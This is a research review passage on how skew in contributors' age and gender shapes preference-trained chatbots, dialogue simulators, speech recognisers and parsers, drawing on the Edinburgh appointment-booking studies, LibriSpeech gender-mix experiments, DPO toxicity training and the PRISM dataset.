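Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) prove in *Distributional Preference Learning* that when the training data don't identify who made each judgement, a reward model ranks replies by their Borda count, the average probability that a contributor prefers a reply to the alternatives. With only two replies, the one that most contributors prefer ranks higher. A comparison also doesn't record how much the choice matters to the contributor. In their hypothetical example, a chatbot for college applicants learns from mostly high-income customers, who would rather not read about Pell Grants, an American aid programme for low-income students. The chatbot then mentions the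 grants less, which helps most users slightly and badly hurts the ones who need the money.

Training can also turn a narrow majority into near-unanimity. Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, analyse the model that would be optimal under reinforcement learning from human feedback or DPO. It gives each reply a probability proportional to

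(probability in the starting model) × (share of people who prefer the reply)^(1/β)

where β is the penalty strength from the DPO formula. Developers typically set β between 0.01 and 0.1, which raises people's preferences to the 10th or 100th power. If β is 0.1 and the starting model gives A and B equal odds, the invented 55.6% becomes about 90%, and 40% becomes about 2%. Changing who does the ranking would take the model from usually giving reply A to almost never giving it. Real training only approximates this optimum, so the actual change could be smaller. Slocum and colleagues also point out that favouring the majority can be helpful when disagreement is just noise, but noise wouldn't produce a consistent difference between men and women.

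Training on labels from a skewed pool of people can make a model worse at predicting how opinion is divided, even when its yes-or-no decisions are about as good. Eckman, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning NLP Models with Target Population Perspectives using PAIR*, simulated a population in which half the people were more likely to call a tweet offensive and half were less likely. They trained classifiers on sets of labels in which two-thirds or three-quarters came from the less sensitive half. The classifiers became worse at predicting what proportion of people would find a tweet offensive, and this error grew as the two halves diverged. But their F1 scores, which measure how well they make yes-or-no decisions, were about the same as with a representative pool. The results for hate speech, which was rare in the data, were less clear. A developer who checks only yes-or-no decisions could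 therefore miss the error that a skewed pool introduces.

Kirk and colleagues studied real people's preferences by having participants rate replies from 21 existing models, but they didn't train any models themselves. They drew groups of 100 people, found each group's favourite model, and calculated how well it would suit the whole population. In the United States, the models favoured by groups of 100 men tended to suit the population less well than those favoured by representative groups of the same size. When participants saw up to four models side by side, even the most popular model was their favourite at most 45% of the time.

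### When skew is harmless

Skew does no harm if the groups ask similar things and prefer similar replies. In the formula from Rolf and colleagues, a is then zero and any mix of groups gives the same error. *Creativity Benchmark* (2025), which compared models on marketing ideas, found that ratings were broadly consistent across four age groups between 25 and 64. This is weak evidence that age groups prefer similar replies, because the models barely differed for anyone, which left little for the groups to disagree about. Most models scored within 0.15 of zero on a scale where a difference of 0.3 means winning 57% of comparisons. People aged 65 to 74 contributed only 97 evaluations.

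Skew can also be harmless if the smaller group still supplies enough examples. A tenth of a million dialogues is 100,000, which may be enough to learn how a group asks for things, while a tenth of 500 is only 50. The smaller group also benefits from everyone else's data where the groups share traits. Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025) found in *SharedRep-RLHF* that learning such traits jointly worked better than fitting a separate reward model to each group. But a large dataset doesn't help with judgement shift if the developer pools the judgements. If men outnumber women nine to one, men's preferences dominate whether there are a thousand comparisons or ten million.

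The larger group's behaviour may include the smaller group's. Suppose younger people ask for both brief and detailed explanations, and older people ask only for detailed ones. Dialogues with younger people contain examples of everything older people do, but a model trained only on dialogues with older people would have no examples of requests for brief explanations. The direction of the skew therefore matters as well as its size. Researchers have tested this by training dialogue systems on older or younger users alone.

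Demographic groups seem to overlap a good deal in what they ask about. When Kirk and colleagues sorted opening messages into small clusters by meaning, 84% of the clusters were at least as demographically mixed as random sampling would produce. But the participants were all English-speaking crowdworkers, and people who never use crowdwork platforms might ask about different things.

Theoretical work supports the idea that input shift alone needn't be a problem. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift* (2023) considers cases where the right answer to a question is the same in both populations and the model can represent the true relationship exactly. For a large class of such problems, ordinary training on the skewed data does as well as any method could, up to a constant factor. Ordinary training may still do badly if the data contains little information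 about the questions the target population asks. It is also doubtful that a language model can represent the true relationship exactly.

### Does broad pretraining make contributors' demographics unimportant?

Before fine-tuning, a language model has learned from far more text than any group of contributors could write. This makes the contributors' age and gender unimportant only if pretraining fills the gaps contributors leave, fine-tuning adds little of its own, and what it does add doesn't depend on who the contributors are.

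The case for pretraining filling gaps is fairly good. Cohen-Wang, Vendrow and Mądry (2024), in *Ask Your Distribution Shift if Pre-Training is Right for You*, analyse logistic regression, a simple classifier that adds up weighted features of its input. They prove that fine-tuning it to convergence produces

final weights = a part set by the fine-tuning data + the part of the starting weights that the data doesn't affect

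Pretraining can therefore change how the classifier treats an input only if that input is unlike any in the fine-tuning data. Experiments with image models gave similar results. Some pretrained models did much better on sketches than their accuracy on ordinary photographs would predict. On a new set of photographs resembling the old ones, none of 55 models beat its predicted accuracy by more than 1.8 percentage points.

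By analogy, pretraining could help a chatbot answer a question about a hearing aid even if no contributor ever mentioned one. It would help much less with a question about a difficult manager if mostly male contributors had already ranked replies on that subject. The analogy isn't exact, because the penalty in preference training preserves some of the starting model's influence even on questions the data covers. With the invented 55.6% majority for A and β at 0.1, the trained model would give A only about a third of the time if the starting model had favoured B by 20 to 1. With β at 0.01, the majority would far outweigh that starting preference.

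Pretraining text is also skewed, as the shortage of women in Fucci and colleagues' Wikipedia samples suggests. It can still fill a coverage gap if it includes enough relevant text. The skew matters more if the model is supposed to learn what people prefer from that text.

The superficial alignment hypothesis holds that a model learns nearly all its knowledge in pretraining, and that fine-tuning mostly brings this knowledge out. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, made the idea measurable by looking for the shortest program that gets a model to perform a task well. For some tasks in mathematics, translation and instruction following, as little as 151 kilobytes was enough to adapt a model to perform strongly.

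This is good evidence that fine-tuning can be small, but a small change can still be important. Choosing between replies A and B takes one bit of information, and 151 kilobytes is about 1.2 million bits, which is more than enough to encode one group's tastes. Vergara-Browne and colleagues also found that models with only pretraining could need programs of megabytes or gigabytes to reach their best performance, and that later training cut this by several orders of magnitude. None of their tasks included questions that groups of people disagree on.

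Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) did examine such questions in *Value Drifts*, by fine-tuning the same pretrained models on two datasets and tracking the positions the models took on subjects such as immigration and abortion. Training a small Llama model on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, raised the probability of a neutral answer about immigration by 38 percentage points, with most of the increase in the first tenth of training. Training it on Alpaca, a synthetic dataset, raised the probability of a neutral answer by one point and of an answer supporting immigration by 15, so pretraining had clearly not fixed the model's position.

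Later training on a standard preference dataset had less effect, which gives the argument some support. Bhatia and colleagues call the changes minimal and explain that the preferred and rejected replies in such datasets usually express similar values. But one training method raised support on climate change by 27 points, and preference training could reshape the models' positions when the paired replies clearly differed in values. The comparison between WildChat and Alpaca shows that the choice of fine-tuning data matters. It doesn't show that more women or older people among the contributors would have changed the result, because it doesn't isolate the contributors' age or gender, and language models wrote the replies in both datasets.

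A narrow dataset can be better than a broad one. Cohen-Wang and colleagues trained a model to recognise blond hair in photographs of celebrities, of whom 24% of the women but only 2% of the men were blond. A pretrained model that learned from the full dataset did poorly on blond men, probably because it relied on gender to predict hair colour. They then fine-tuned the same pretrained model on just 64 images of women, in which every photograph was paired with a copy edited to show the opposite hair colour. The resulting model was accurate overall and much more reliable on its worst group. But this dataset was skewed in who appeared in the photographs, not in who labelled them, and men and women presumably agree on who is blond. If they disagree on how to deal with a difficult manager, as they may, 64 judgements from one gender would teach the model that gender's view.

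## Experiments that train on one age or gender group and test on another

Between 2008 and 2010, a team centred on the University of Edinburgh built simulated users from only older or only younger people's conversations, trained dialogue policies with them, and tested the policies on both age groups. No later study seems to have tested age skew in dialogue so directly. The systems booked appointments and predate large language models, so their scores are weak evidence of how a modern chatbot would perform. But the systems were simple enough for the team to identify exactly what one age group's data lacked.

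### Fifty people booking appointments

*The MATCH corpus* (Georgila, Wolters and colleagues, 2010) describes recordings of 26 older people, aged 52 to 84, and 24 younger people, aged 18 to 29. The researchers matched the two groups for education and gender. Each person booked nine health care appointments by talking to what seemed to be a computer, but a hidden person did the listening and understanding. Three of the 450 dialogues were not recorded, leaving 447.

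The nine versions of the system differed in how many options they offered at once and in how they confirmed each choice. All of them required users to choose the health professional first, then the half-day, then the half-hour slot. If a user volunteered a convenient time early, the system ignored it and asked for it later.

Older and younger people were equally successful at booking appointments and remembering them, but they talked to the system quite differently. Over the nine dialogues, the average older person performed 126 speech acts (things done by speaking, such as accepting an offer or saying thank you), and the average younger person 73. Older people also took the initiative more often (15 times on average, compared with three) and made more social remarks (26, compared with five). Bost and Moore later found, in *An Analysis of Older Users' Interactions with Spoken Dialogue Systems*,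 that politeness was among the main reasons older people's dialogues ran longer.

The team coded everything a person said in one turn as a single action, made up of one or more speech acts and their topics. For example, "I'd like to see the diabetes nurse on Thursday morning" is one action in which the person accepts a professional and volunteers a half-day. Older people used 389 distinct actions. Younger people used 125, all of which older people also used, so the younger people's data lacked 264 of the older people's actions.

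Many of these actions may have been rare, and some came from very few people. Only seven participants, all older, told the system which times they couldn't make, and one of them supplied 52% of the cases. A different sample of 26 older people might have produced a rather different list.

### Simulated users from one age group

Georgila, Wolters and Moore (2008), in *Simulating the Behaviour of Older versus Younger Users*, turned the recordings into simulated users. They used three-grams, which are runs of three consecutive actions: something the person did, the system's response, and what the person did next. As in the simplest simulated users, the frequencies come from counting, but here they depend on the person's previous action as well as the system's:

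P(next action | previous user action, system action) = count of all three in sequence / count of the first two in sequence

Longer runs would capture more context, but 389 user actions and 31 system actions already give about 12,000 possible pairs to condition on, far more than 447 short dialogues could cover. Runs of two, four and five actions gave similar results.

The researchers trained on dialogues from older people, younger people or everyone, and always tested on people whose dialogues they had left out of training. They compared each simulated action with what the real person did at that point. Precision is the percentage of the simulated speech acts that the real person also performed, and recall is the percentage of the real person's speech acts that the simulation produced. If a woman agrees to see a nurse and also suggests Thursday, a simulated user that only agrees to see the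 nurse has a precision of 100% and a recall of 50%. Perplexity measures how uncertain the model is about the next action, so lower is better. A perplexity of 4 is equivalent to choosing among four equally likely actions.

| Tested on | Trained on | Perplexity | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older | Older | 18.1 | 42.8 | 39.8 |
| Older | Younger | 19.6 | 34.2 | 25.1 |
| Older | Everyone | 18.7 | 41.1 | 35.9 |
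| Younger | Older | 5.7 | 44.8 | 60.6 |
| Younger | Younger | 3.7 | 50.5 | 54.1 |
| Younger | Everyone | 3.8 | 45.8 | 58.5 |
| Everyone | Older | 10.3 | 43.7 | 47.2 |
| Everyone | Younger | 9.3 | 40.3 | 33.3 |
| Everyone | Everyone | 9.3 | 43.2 | 43.4 |

Training on younger people's dialogues lowered recall for older people from 39.8 to 25.1. Training on older people's dialogues raised recall for younger people from 54.1 to 60.6, but it also lowered precision from 50.5 to 44.8 and raised perplexity from 3.7 to 5.7. A likely reason is that a simulated user built from older people's dialogues does more in each turn, so it reproduces more of what a young person does but also adds remarks that the young person would not have made.

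Georgila and colleagues conclude that simulated users trained on older people may also cover younger people's behaviour, but not vice versa. This is right about coverage, but perplexity, which also depends on how often the model expects each action, worsened more for younger people. Training on the other age group raised it by 54% for them and by 8% for older people. Recall matters most for a simulated user meant to produce every kind of behaviour, while precision and perplexity matter for one meant to behave like a typical 22-year-old.

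The models trained on older people may also have benefited from having more data. Multiplying the averages by the number of people gives about 3,300 speech acts from the older group and 1,750 from the younger group, and the paper reports no correction for this difference. But the amount of data can't be the whole explanation, because training on the younger group's smaller dataset still gave better precision and perplexity when testing on younger people.

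The model trained on everyone's data came fairly close to the better single-group model on most measures for both groups. The paper's advice is to collect less data from students and more from older and middle-aged people. The advice about older people follows from the results. Middle-aged people may well have habits of their own, but the study had no participants between 30 and 51.

### The same gap in words and voices

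In *Speech Input from Older Users in Smart Environments* (2009), Vipperla, Wolters and colleagues repeated the comparison on the words in the same recordings. A speech recogniser combines an acoustic model, which links sounds to words, with a language model, which estimates which words are likely to come next. The older group used 373 distinct word forms and the younger group 92. When the language model was trained on younger people's dialogues, 15.57% of the words that older people spoke were missing from its vocabulary. When it was trained on older people's dialogues, 1.38% of the words that younger people spoke were missing.

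The asymmetry was different for voices. With an acoustic model trained mainly on business meetings, the word error rate was 11 percentage points higher for older people than for younger people. This rate counts wrong, missing and extra words as a percentage of the words spoken. Adapting the model to older people's appointment dialogues lowered the error rate for younger people, though adapting it to dialogues from other younger people worked better. Adapting it to younger people's dialogues made recognition worse for older people, even though the added data came from the same task as the test data. Vipperla and colleagues couldn't explain why. If this is typical, adding data from a well-represented group can worsen results for the other group.

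These results come from the same 50 people as the simulation study, so they don't replicate it independently. Möller, Gödde and Wolters provide partial support from a separate set of recordings in *A Corpus Analysis of Spoken Smart-Home Interactions with Older Users*. They found that older and younger people also differed in speaking style and vocabulary when they talked to a smart-home system, but this difference alone doesn't show that a trained system would perform worse.

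### Dialogue policies learned from each age group

In 2010 Georgila, Wolters and Moore, in *Learning Dialogue Strategies from Older and Younger Simulated Users*, used the simulated users to train dialogue policies by reinforcement learning. They set up two schemes of rewards:

- The strict scheme gave 50 points for filling a slot such as the day, 100 for confirming it and 200 for a confirmed appointment. It took away 5 points per turn and 500 for asking about the slots in the wrong order.
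- The flexible scheme kept the points for filled slots and the confirmed appointment and the cost of each turn, but let the policy fill the slots in any order and skip the confirmations.

Under each scheme, the researchers trained one policy on simulated older users and another on simulated younger users, for 30,000 iterations. They then ran 10,000 simulated dialogues for each test condition and scored all the policies by the flexible scheme, which had a maximum score of 190.

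Under the strict scheme, the policy trained with younger simulated users scored 20 points higher than the one trained with older simulated users (95% confidence interval 11 to 30). Under the flexible scheme, the policy trained with older users scored 15 points higher (6 to 24). Each turn deducts 5 points, so these differences are equal to the penalty for three or four turns of conversation.

The policies help explain the result. Both schemes produced nearly the same routine when trained with younger simulated users. It asked for the professional, the half-day and the time slot in turn, confirming each choice while asking the next question. The flexible scheme allowed other orders, but younger people so rarely volunteered information that the policy had little chance to learn how to use it. The policy trained with older simulated users learned to accept what the user offered and didn't always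 ask for confirmation. Older simulated users were a handicap under the strict scheme because most of them didn't keep to the order the policy had to follow.

Younger people's data was therefore better for one design and worse for another, and the choice of reward mattered as much as the choice of people. Averaged over both schemes, the training group made no significant difference (p = 0.09). Georgila and colleagues were somewhat surprised that the flexible policy trained on younger simulated users scored so poorly, given how predictable those users were. They suspect that the 500-point penalty was important for exploiting the regular pattern in younger people's behaviour.

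Nobody tested the policies on real people. The simulated users in the test came from the same recordings as those in training, so running 10,000 dialogues made the scores more precise but didn't reduce the uncertainty from having only 50 participants. The original system had ignored all the information people volunteered. If it had responded, social users might have offered more, or offered it differently, but the recordings contain no evidence about this.

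The tests also had no speech recognition errors, because a person did the listening and the simulations didn't add any errors. This probably favoured the flexible policy, which has to understand longer and less predictable sentences. Recognisers of the time had more trouble with older voices. Vipperla, Wolters and Renals (2012), in *Spoken Dialogue Interfaces for Older People*, report that in recordings from the US Supreme Court the word error rate was 9.3 points higher for speakers aged 60 to 85 than for those aged 30 to 45, and that standard ways of adapting to a speaker did not remove the difference. With that many errors, asking for one thing at a time and confirming it could have been the safer policy for older people too.

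### Simulated users since language models

No published study appears to have repeated the Edinburgh design with large language models. In that design, researchers build a simulated user from one age group's conversations, use it to train a system, and test the system on both groups. Speech recognition research has repeated part of the design. *Out of the Box, into the Clinic?* (2025), a study of recognition for older patients, cites evidence that fine-tuning general models on older people's speech makes them more accurate.

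The closest recent dialogue study, *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026), tests whether simulated users can replace real ones, though it does not train a model on a single age group. It compares how often a customer-service agent built on the language model GPT-4o completed tasks, such as returning an order, for real people in four countries and for a language model playing the customer. With Americans, the agent succeeded in 30.8% of attempts at tasks it had always failed in simulation, but in only 39.0% of attempts at tasks where it had succeeded 60% of the time in simulation.

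The mismatch also depended on who the real people were. Averaged over levels of difficulty, the simulated success rate was off by 11.7 points for white speakers of Standard American English and by 20.3 points for Black speakers of African American Vernacular English. The simulated customers were more polite than real people and asked more questions. They were general-purpose language models, whereas the Edinburgh simulations were based on counts from recorded dialogues, so the Edinburgh error could be larger or smaller. Still, these errors are a good reason not to assume that 15 or 20 points in simulation would have been the same with real callers.

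### Two styles that cut across age

Wolters, Georgila and colleagues (2009), in *Being Old Doesn't Mean Acting Old*, analysed the same recordings without first sorting people by age. They described each person by 34 features, such as how many words they used and how often they said "please", and used clustering algorithms to group similar people. They found two styles, which they called social and factual. Social users treated the system like a human receptionist, while factual users gave short answers and followed its lead.

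After removing two older outliers, the researchers ran four analyses on different sets of features, which agreed about 41 of the remaining 48 people.

| | Social | Factual |
|---|---|---|
| Older | 11 | 8 |
| Younger | 1 | 21 |

Of all the older participants, 35% were factual, including those whom a majority of the analyses placed in that group. They took the initiative 1.4 times on average over the nine dialogues, about as often as factual younger people (1.8), while older social users did so 19 times. Much of the difference between the age groups in the simulation study therefore came from the older social users.

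Some of this similarity is built in, since the algorithms grouped people by their behaviour. Satisfaction ratings are a better check because the clustering didn't use them. Social users were significantly less satisfied with the system than factual users, but older and younger factual users didn't differ significantly in satisfaction. Factual users made fewer social remarks as they got used to the system, while social users barely changed.

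Gender, years of education and scores on four cognitive tests did not predict which older people would be social, though the study had so few participants that it could easily have missed a modest effect. Wolters and colleagues still make a reasonable case for adapting a system to how someone talks rather than to their age.

A set of training dialogues can therefore have a balanced mix of ages and still lack the social style. Most of the older participants came from a university psychology department's volunteer pool, and the researchers thought these volunteers might be unusually open to new experiences and interested in technology. A project that recruits older people who are comfortable with computers may mostly get users with the factual style. Recruiting more older people is still the obvious way to find social users, since only one of the 12 clear cases was young.

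### Varying the share of women in speech data

No one seems to have run a gender version of the Edinburgh experiments in dialogue. The closest work trained speech recognisers, where differences between men's and women's voices give a clear reason to expect an effect. *Gender Representation in French Broadcast Corpora and Its Impact on ASR Performance* (Garnerin and colleagues, 2019) found an average word error rate of 42.9% for women and 34.3% for men. But the gap was significant only among occasional speakers, not regular presenters, and it disappeared for prepared speech. Data like this can't separate the effect of women's smaller share of the training data from the effect of the kind of speech.

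Garnerin, Rossato and Besacier (2021), in *Investigating the Impact of Gender Representation in ASR Training Data*, controlled the gender mix of training data drawn from LibriSpeech, a collection of English audiobooks read by volunteers. They trained three speech recognisers from scratch on 3,816 books each, with women reading 30%, 50% or 70% of the books. They trained two more on 2,671 books each, one with only female readers and the other with only male readers. The table gives the average word error rates on books read by people who weren't in the training data.

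| Books read by women | Error for women | Error for men | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 14.7% | 9.1% | 12.3% |
| 30% | 10.9% | 8.3% | 9.7% |
| 50% | 11.0% | 9.1% | 10.2% |
| 70% | 9.6% | 8.3% | 9.0% |
| 100% | 10.9% | 12.7% | 11.7% |

Leaving women out altogether clearly worsened results for them. Between 30% and 70%, the overall error didn't differ significantly, but the gap between women and men was significant only at 30%. This roughly fits the diminishing returns that Rolf and colleagues describe, in which a group's first examples help most. The models trained on one gender also had 30% less data, so the table somewhat overstates the effect of excluding a group.

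The choice of individual readers affected the error more than the gender split did. Garnerin and colleagues drew two more sets of books, again half read by women and half by men, and the overall errors were 9.3% and 7.7%, compared with 10.2% for the original balanced set. Changing the readers while keeping the same split therefore moved the error by up to 2.5 points, whereas changing the split from 30% to 70% moved it by at most 1.2 points.

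This makes a later, finer-grained experiment hard to interpret. In *Exploring Gender Disparities in Automatic Speech Recognition Technology*, ElGhazaly, Mirheidari and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a small version of OpenAI's pretrained recogniser Whisper on 11 mixes of LibriSpeech, ranging from no women to only women. The lowest overall error, 7.58%, came with 70% women, and they suggest that the best mix may not be even. But the error was 9.12% with 60% women and 9.91% with 80%, and gender doesn't obviously explain such jumps. When men had read 90% of the training files, the model was worse on men (9.62%) than on women (8.15%). These differences seem more likely to reflect which readers ended up in each set. ElGhazaly and colleagues point to the range of pitch in the training voices as a possible factor.

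The evidence is clearer that pretraining and fine-tuning on the task made the gender mix of the training data matter less. Before fine-tuning, Whisper's error was 11.69% for women and 9.07% for men. Fine-tuning on men alone lowered it to 8.48% for women and 8.42% for men.

The effect also depends on the task. In *Don't speak too fast* (2021), researchers pretrained speech models on data with different gender mixes and tested them on several tasks. In speaker identification, accuracy for women dropped quickly as the share of male voices rose, and the reverse was true for men. Emotion recognition was hardly affected. A small amount of speech from the missing gender was often enough to match the results of balanced data.

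### Parsers trained on men's or women's writing

In the best-known experiment on written language, *Women's Syntactic Resilience and Men's Grammatical Luck* (2019), Garimella, Banea and colleagues used *Wall Street Journal* articles by 96 women and 283 men. They trained a parser, a program that works out which words in a sentence depend on which, on sentences by women, by men or by both. The parser got about 83.1% of the words right in women's sentences, whether it was trained on women's writing or men's. On men's sentences, it got 83.2% right when trained on men's writing and 81.2% when trained on women's. Garimella and colleagues concluded that women's writing was more varied and that men were lucky their writing dominated the training data.

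Go and Falenska (2024), in *Is there Gender Bias in Dependency Parsing?*, reran the experiments with six random starting points for each model and could not reproduce this pattern, which resembles the Edinburgh result with gender in place of age. They found a probable cause in how the original study had equalised the number of sentences from women and men. It matched each woman's sentence with a man's of similar length, beginning with the longest, and used a looser rule when suitable matches ran out. In the full collection, men's sentences averaged 0.24 fewer words and punctuation marks than women's, but after the matching they averaged 3.19 more. Longer sentences are harder to parse, so the matching had made the men's test harder.

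In the new English results, parsers still did slightly better when the writers in training and testing were of the same gender, linking about 0.7 percentage points more words to the right place. The difference was statistically significant for both women and men. German newspaper text gave a similar result with one type of parser but not with another. In English, training on a mix of women's and men's writing gave the best result for each group or came within 0.2 points of it. Newspaper editing probably removes some of the differences between writers, and Garimella and colleagues expected larger differences in informal text, which would include most of what people type to a chatbot.

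## Experiments that train language models on one group's feedback

Chatbots learn much of their manner from people's judgements of replies, which the experiments with audiobooks and newspaper articles did not involve. The closest equivalent for language models is *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, 2025). The researchers trained some models on women's ratings and others on men's, then compared how toxic the models' replies were.

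### Women's and men's toxicity ratings

The researchers took prompts from existing collections of provocative, biased or harmful requests and used keywords to keep those related to gender. A 7-billion-parameter model without safety filtering wrote the replies. The researchers sometimes gave it an instruction first, such as to answer as an empathetic person or as someone who believes in patriarchy. They selected 1,761 of the 37,884 prompt-reply pairs and translated them into German.

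The researchers recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany, including 549 women and 510 men, through Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for pay. Each person rated five randomly drawn replies on a five-point scale for toxicity, emotional awareness, sensitivity, stereotyping and helpfulness. This produced 5,475 ratings of each quality, about three per reply.

Ali and colleagues report that men rated the replies 18% less toxic than women did. The 18% is a difference in odds, not in scores. The odds that a man gave a higher toxicity rating were 0.82 times those of a woman of the same age group, country, ethnicity and politics. If the woman had a 50% chance of calling a reply toxic, the man's chance would be about 45%.

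For training, the researchers took equal numbers of ratings from women and men. They turned the ratings into pairs, with the better-rated reply as the preferred one, and used DPO to train seven open models of 1 to 14 billion parameters. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini then scored the trained models' replies from 0 (not toxic) to 1 (highly toxic). Averaged over the seven models, training on women's ratings gave a toxicity score 0.035 lower than training on men's (p = 0.002). Emotional awareness did not differ significantly between the two. On a general-knowledge test of 1,000 questions, the two versions of each model scored within 1.9 percentage points of each other.

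The 18% alone doesn't quite explain the 0.035, because DPO learns from which of two replies people rated better. If men had marked every reply a little less toxic, they would have put the replies in the same order as women did, and the models would have learned much the same thing. Men and women must have ordered some replies differently, or men must have given more replies the same rating, which would leave the models less to learn from.

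The gap could also have come from the particular people who took part rather than their gender. All seven models learned from the same women and the same men, so repeating the training on more models does little to show whether other participants would have produced the same gap. In the speech experiments by Garnerin and colleagues, changing the individual readers affected the error more than changing the gender split did. Training on two random mixed-gender groups would have shown how large a gap arises without any difference in gender, but Ali and colleagues did not do this.

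### The size of the gender effect

Other decisions about the same ratings had larger effects on toxicity.

| Change in training | Drop in toxicity score |
|---|---|
| Women's ratings instead of men's | 0.035 |
| Five-point ratings instead of yes-or-no ratings | 0.044 |
| All ratings instead of a majority vote | 0.084 |
| All ratings instead of only unanimous ones | 0.203 |

Keeping all the ratings instead of taking a majority vote made more than twice as much difference as the raters' gender. The loss of data can't fully explain this. Majority voting reduces about three ratings per reply to one, but so does averaging, which lowered toxicity by 0.229 compared with the untrained models, almost as much as keeping every rating (0.242). Majority voting lowered it by 0.158, and picking one person's rating at random lowered it by 0.146.

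Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement carries useful information and that a majority vote suppresses minority views, but a simpler explanation may account for much of the gap. With about three raters and five possible answers, all three will often choose different answers, and the researchers broke ties at random. A majority vote would then often amount to picking one rating at random, which would explain why the two methods did about equally well.

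The 0.035 difference also comes from an extreme comparison, between only women and only men. A real project would more likely move from a mostly male pool to a balanced one. If the effect is proportional to the share of men, going from 89% to 50% would lower the toxicity score by about 0.014. Preference training can exaggerate a narrow majority, so the true change might not be proportional, but it would have to be several times larger than 0.014 to match the effect of abandoning the majority vote.

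Women also disagreed a good deal among themselves, as did men. Within each gender, Krippendorff's alpha for toxicity ratings was 0.38, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. A developer therefore can't predict a rater's judgments very well just from knowing that she is a woman.

### No comparison by age

Ali and colleagues trained models only on ratings of toxicity and emotional awareness. Age had no consistent effect on either rating, so they didn't compare models trained on different age groups. Age did affect helpfulness ratings. Participants aged 51 to 60 had 41% lower odds of giving a higher helpfulness rating than those aged 18 to 30. People over 60 didn't differ significantly from the youngest group, but there were only 46 of them, so the estimate is imprecise.

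Leaving age out was reasonable given what the researchers wanted to study. But participants aged 51 to 60 were less satisfied with helpfulness, which is probably what matters most to someone deciding whether a chatbot is worth using. Nobody knows whether training on this group's helpfulness ratings would have produced a model they liked better. Its 94 members supplied only about 470 such ratings, which is not much to train on.

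OpinionGPT is a language model with small add-ons, each trained on text from a single group, such as men, women, people over 30 or "old people". *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) compares how well a group is represented by its add-on and by a model instructed to answer as a member of the group. The model that represents a group better may not serve it better, since an older person may not want a chatbot that shares the typical opinions of older people.

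### What a lower toxicity score means for women

In the experiment by Ali and colleagues, participants rated existing replies to prompts that other people had written. The results can therefore reflect judgement shift, where groups disagree about the same reply, but not input shift or a coverage gap. Ratings of fixed prompts can't show whether women would have asked about different things. The prompts were mostly about gender, and the replies came from a model with no safety filtering. Men and women seem more likely to disagree about such material than about a recipe or a spreadsheet formula, so the effect in ordinary conversations may be smaller.

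A less toxic model isn't necessarily better for women, and no women talked to the trained models or rated their replies. A model can also lower its toxicity score by becoming bland or evasive, and the researchers didn't measure how helpful the models were after training. GPT-4o-mini scored every reply by a single standard of toxicity. Two human experts checked its scores on 50 replies and agreed with it 85% of the time, which is somewhat reassuring but doesn't show that most women would share its standard.

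### PRISM: people who rate their own conversations

The PRISM dataset avoids some of these problems because its participants chose what to talk about. Kirk and colleagues recruited 1,500 people through Prolific in late 2023 and asked them about their backgrounds and what they wanted from an AI system. 1,396 of them then talked to language models, producing 8,011 conversations.

PRISM asked each participant for two conversations on any subject, two on something the participant valued and two on something controversial in the participant's community. Up to four models, drawn from a set of 21, replied to each opening message. The participant rated each reply on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The software recorded the rating as a score from 1 to 100 but did not show the number. The best-rated model then continued the conversation, offering two replies at each turn for the participant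 to rate. The models were instructed to keep replies to 50 words or fewer, to reduce the influence of length on the ratings. Unlike OpenAssistant, PRISM gave its raters no guidelines on what makes a good reply.

Kirk and colleagues recruited 300 people in each of the United Kingdom and the United States to match the population by age, gender and ethnicity. In other countries, they balanced men and women where they could. Overall, 50.5% of participants were men and 47.9% were women. About 20% were 55 or over, a higher share than among the people who wrote or rated dialogues for LaMDA and Sparrow, though only 7% were 65 or over.

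In the first of their three analyses, the researchers tested whether people's identity predicts what they talk about. They grouped opening messages into 22 topics and estimated how gender, age, birth region, ethnicity and religion affected the chance of choosing each one. Identity had some predictive power, but the instructions also had a strong effect. The choice of every topic except climate change was significantly related to whether the researchers had asked for something controversial, something personal or anything at all. The topics in a dataset therefore depend on how a project words its request as well as on who answers it.

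Kirk and colleagues found that people's preferences differed even when they asked the same question, so differences in topic don't explain all of the disagreement. In one set of near-identical messages, seven religious and seven non-religious people asked whether God exists. But the finding is about individuals and doesn't show that people of the same age or gender agree with one another.

### Which models different groups prefer

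The second analysis ranked the 21 models by how often participants preferred each one to another. To make topics more comparable, it included only the 1,246 participants who had completed equal numbers of each kind of conversation.

The rankings changed with the participants' region. Mistral-7b rose seven places among participants in Africa, and llama-7b fell seven places among those in Asia. However, PRISM had only 118 participants from Africa and 60 from Asia. When Kirk and colleagues drew random groups of 100 people from the whole dataset, support was spread fairly evenly across the top ten models, and the order varied a lot from one draw to the next. Some of the regional differences could therefore be due to chance. The researchers don't highlight any comparable change by age or gender.

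The topic of conversation also affected the rankings. Zephyr-7b did well in controversial conversations and badly in open ones, while Claude 2 did the opposite. If one group brings up controversial subjects more often, it could appear to prefer zephyr-7b even if its members judge replies the same way as everyone else. Kirk and colleagues found that participants gave lower scores to replies that refused to engage, but refusals, length and formatting together explained only 6% of the variation in scores.

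### Who chooses the model and who has to use it

In the third analysis, the researchers simulated a small group choosing one model for everyone, then measured how highly the population rated that model and how often people would have picked it themselves.

Kirk and colleagues compared groups of 10, 20, 50 and 100 people and found that smaller groups were more likely to choose a model that suited the population badly, even when they came from a representative sample. A balanced pool can therefore make a poor choice because it has too few people. On the OpenAssistant platform, only three people had to rank each set of replies.

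For any target level of satisfaction among the American population, representative groups of 100 people were at least as likely to reach it as groups of 100 men. Drawing participants from only one demographic group also tended to make people outside it worse off. The researchers ran the same test with groups of people aged 45 or over, but their examples of this pattern involve gender and ethnicity, not age.

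Groups of 100 white Americans seemed to choose at least as well, on average, for the whole population as representative groups did, but their choices left non-white people worse off. A developer who checked only the average rating would have had no reason to object to an all-white group.

The simulation examines only how skew could affect the choice between finished models, which developers make when, for example, they decide which version to release. All 21 models already existed, so the results don't show how much a model's behaviour would change if a different group supplied its training data.

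### Models trained on PRISM's ratings

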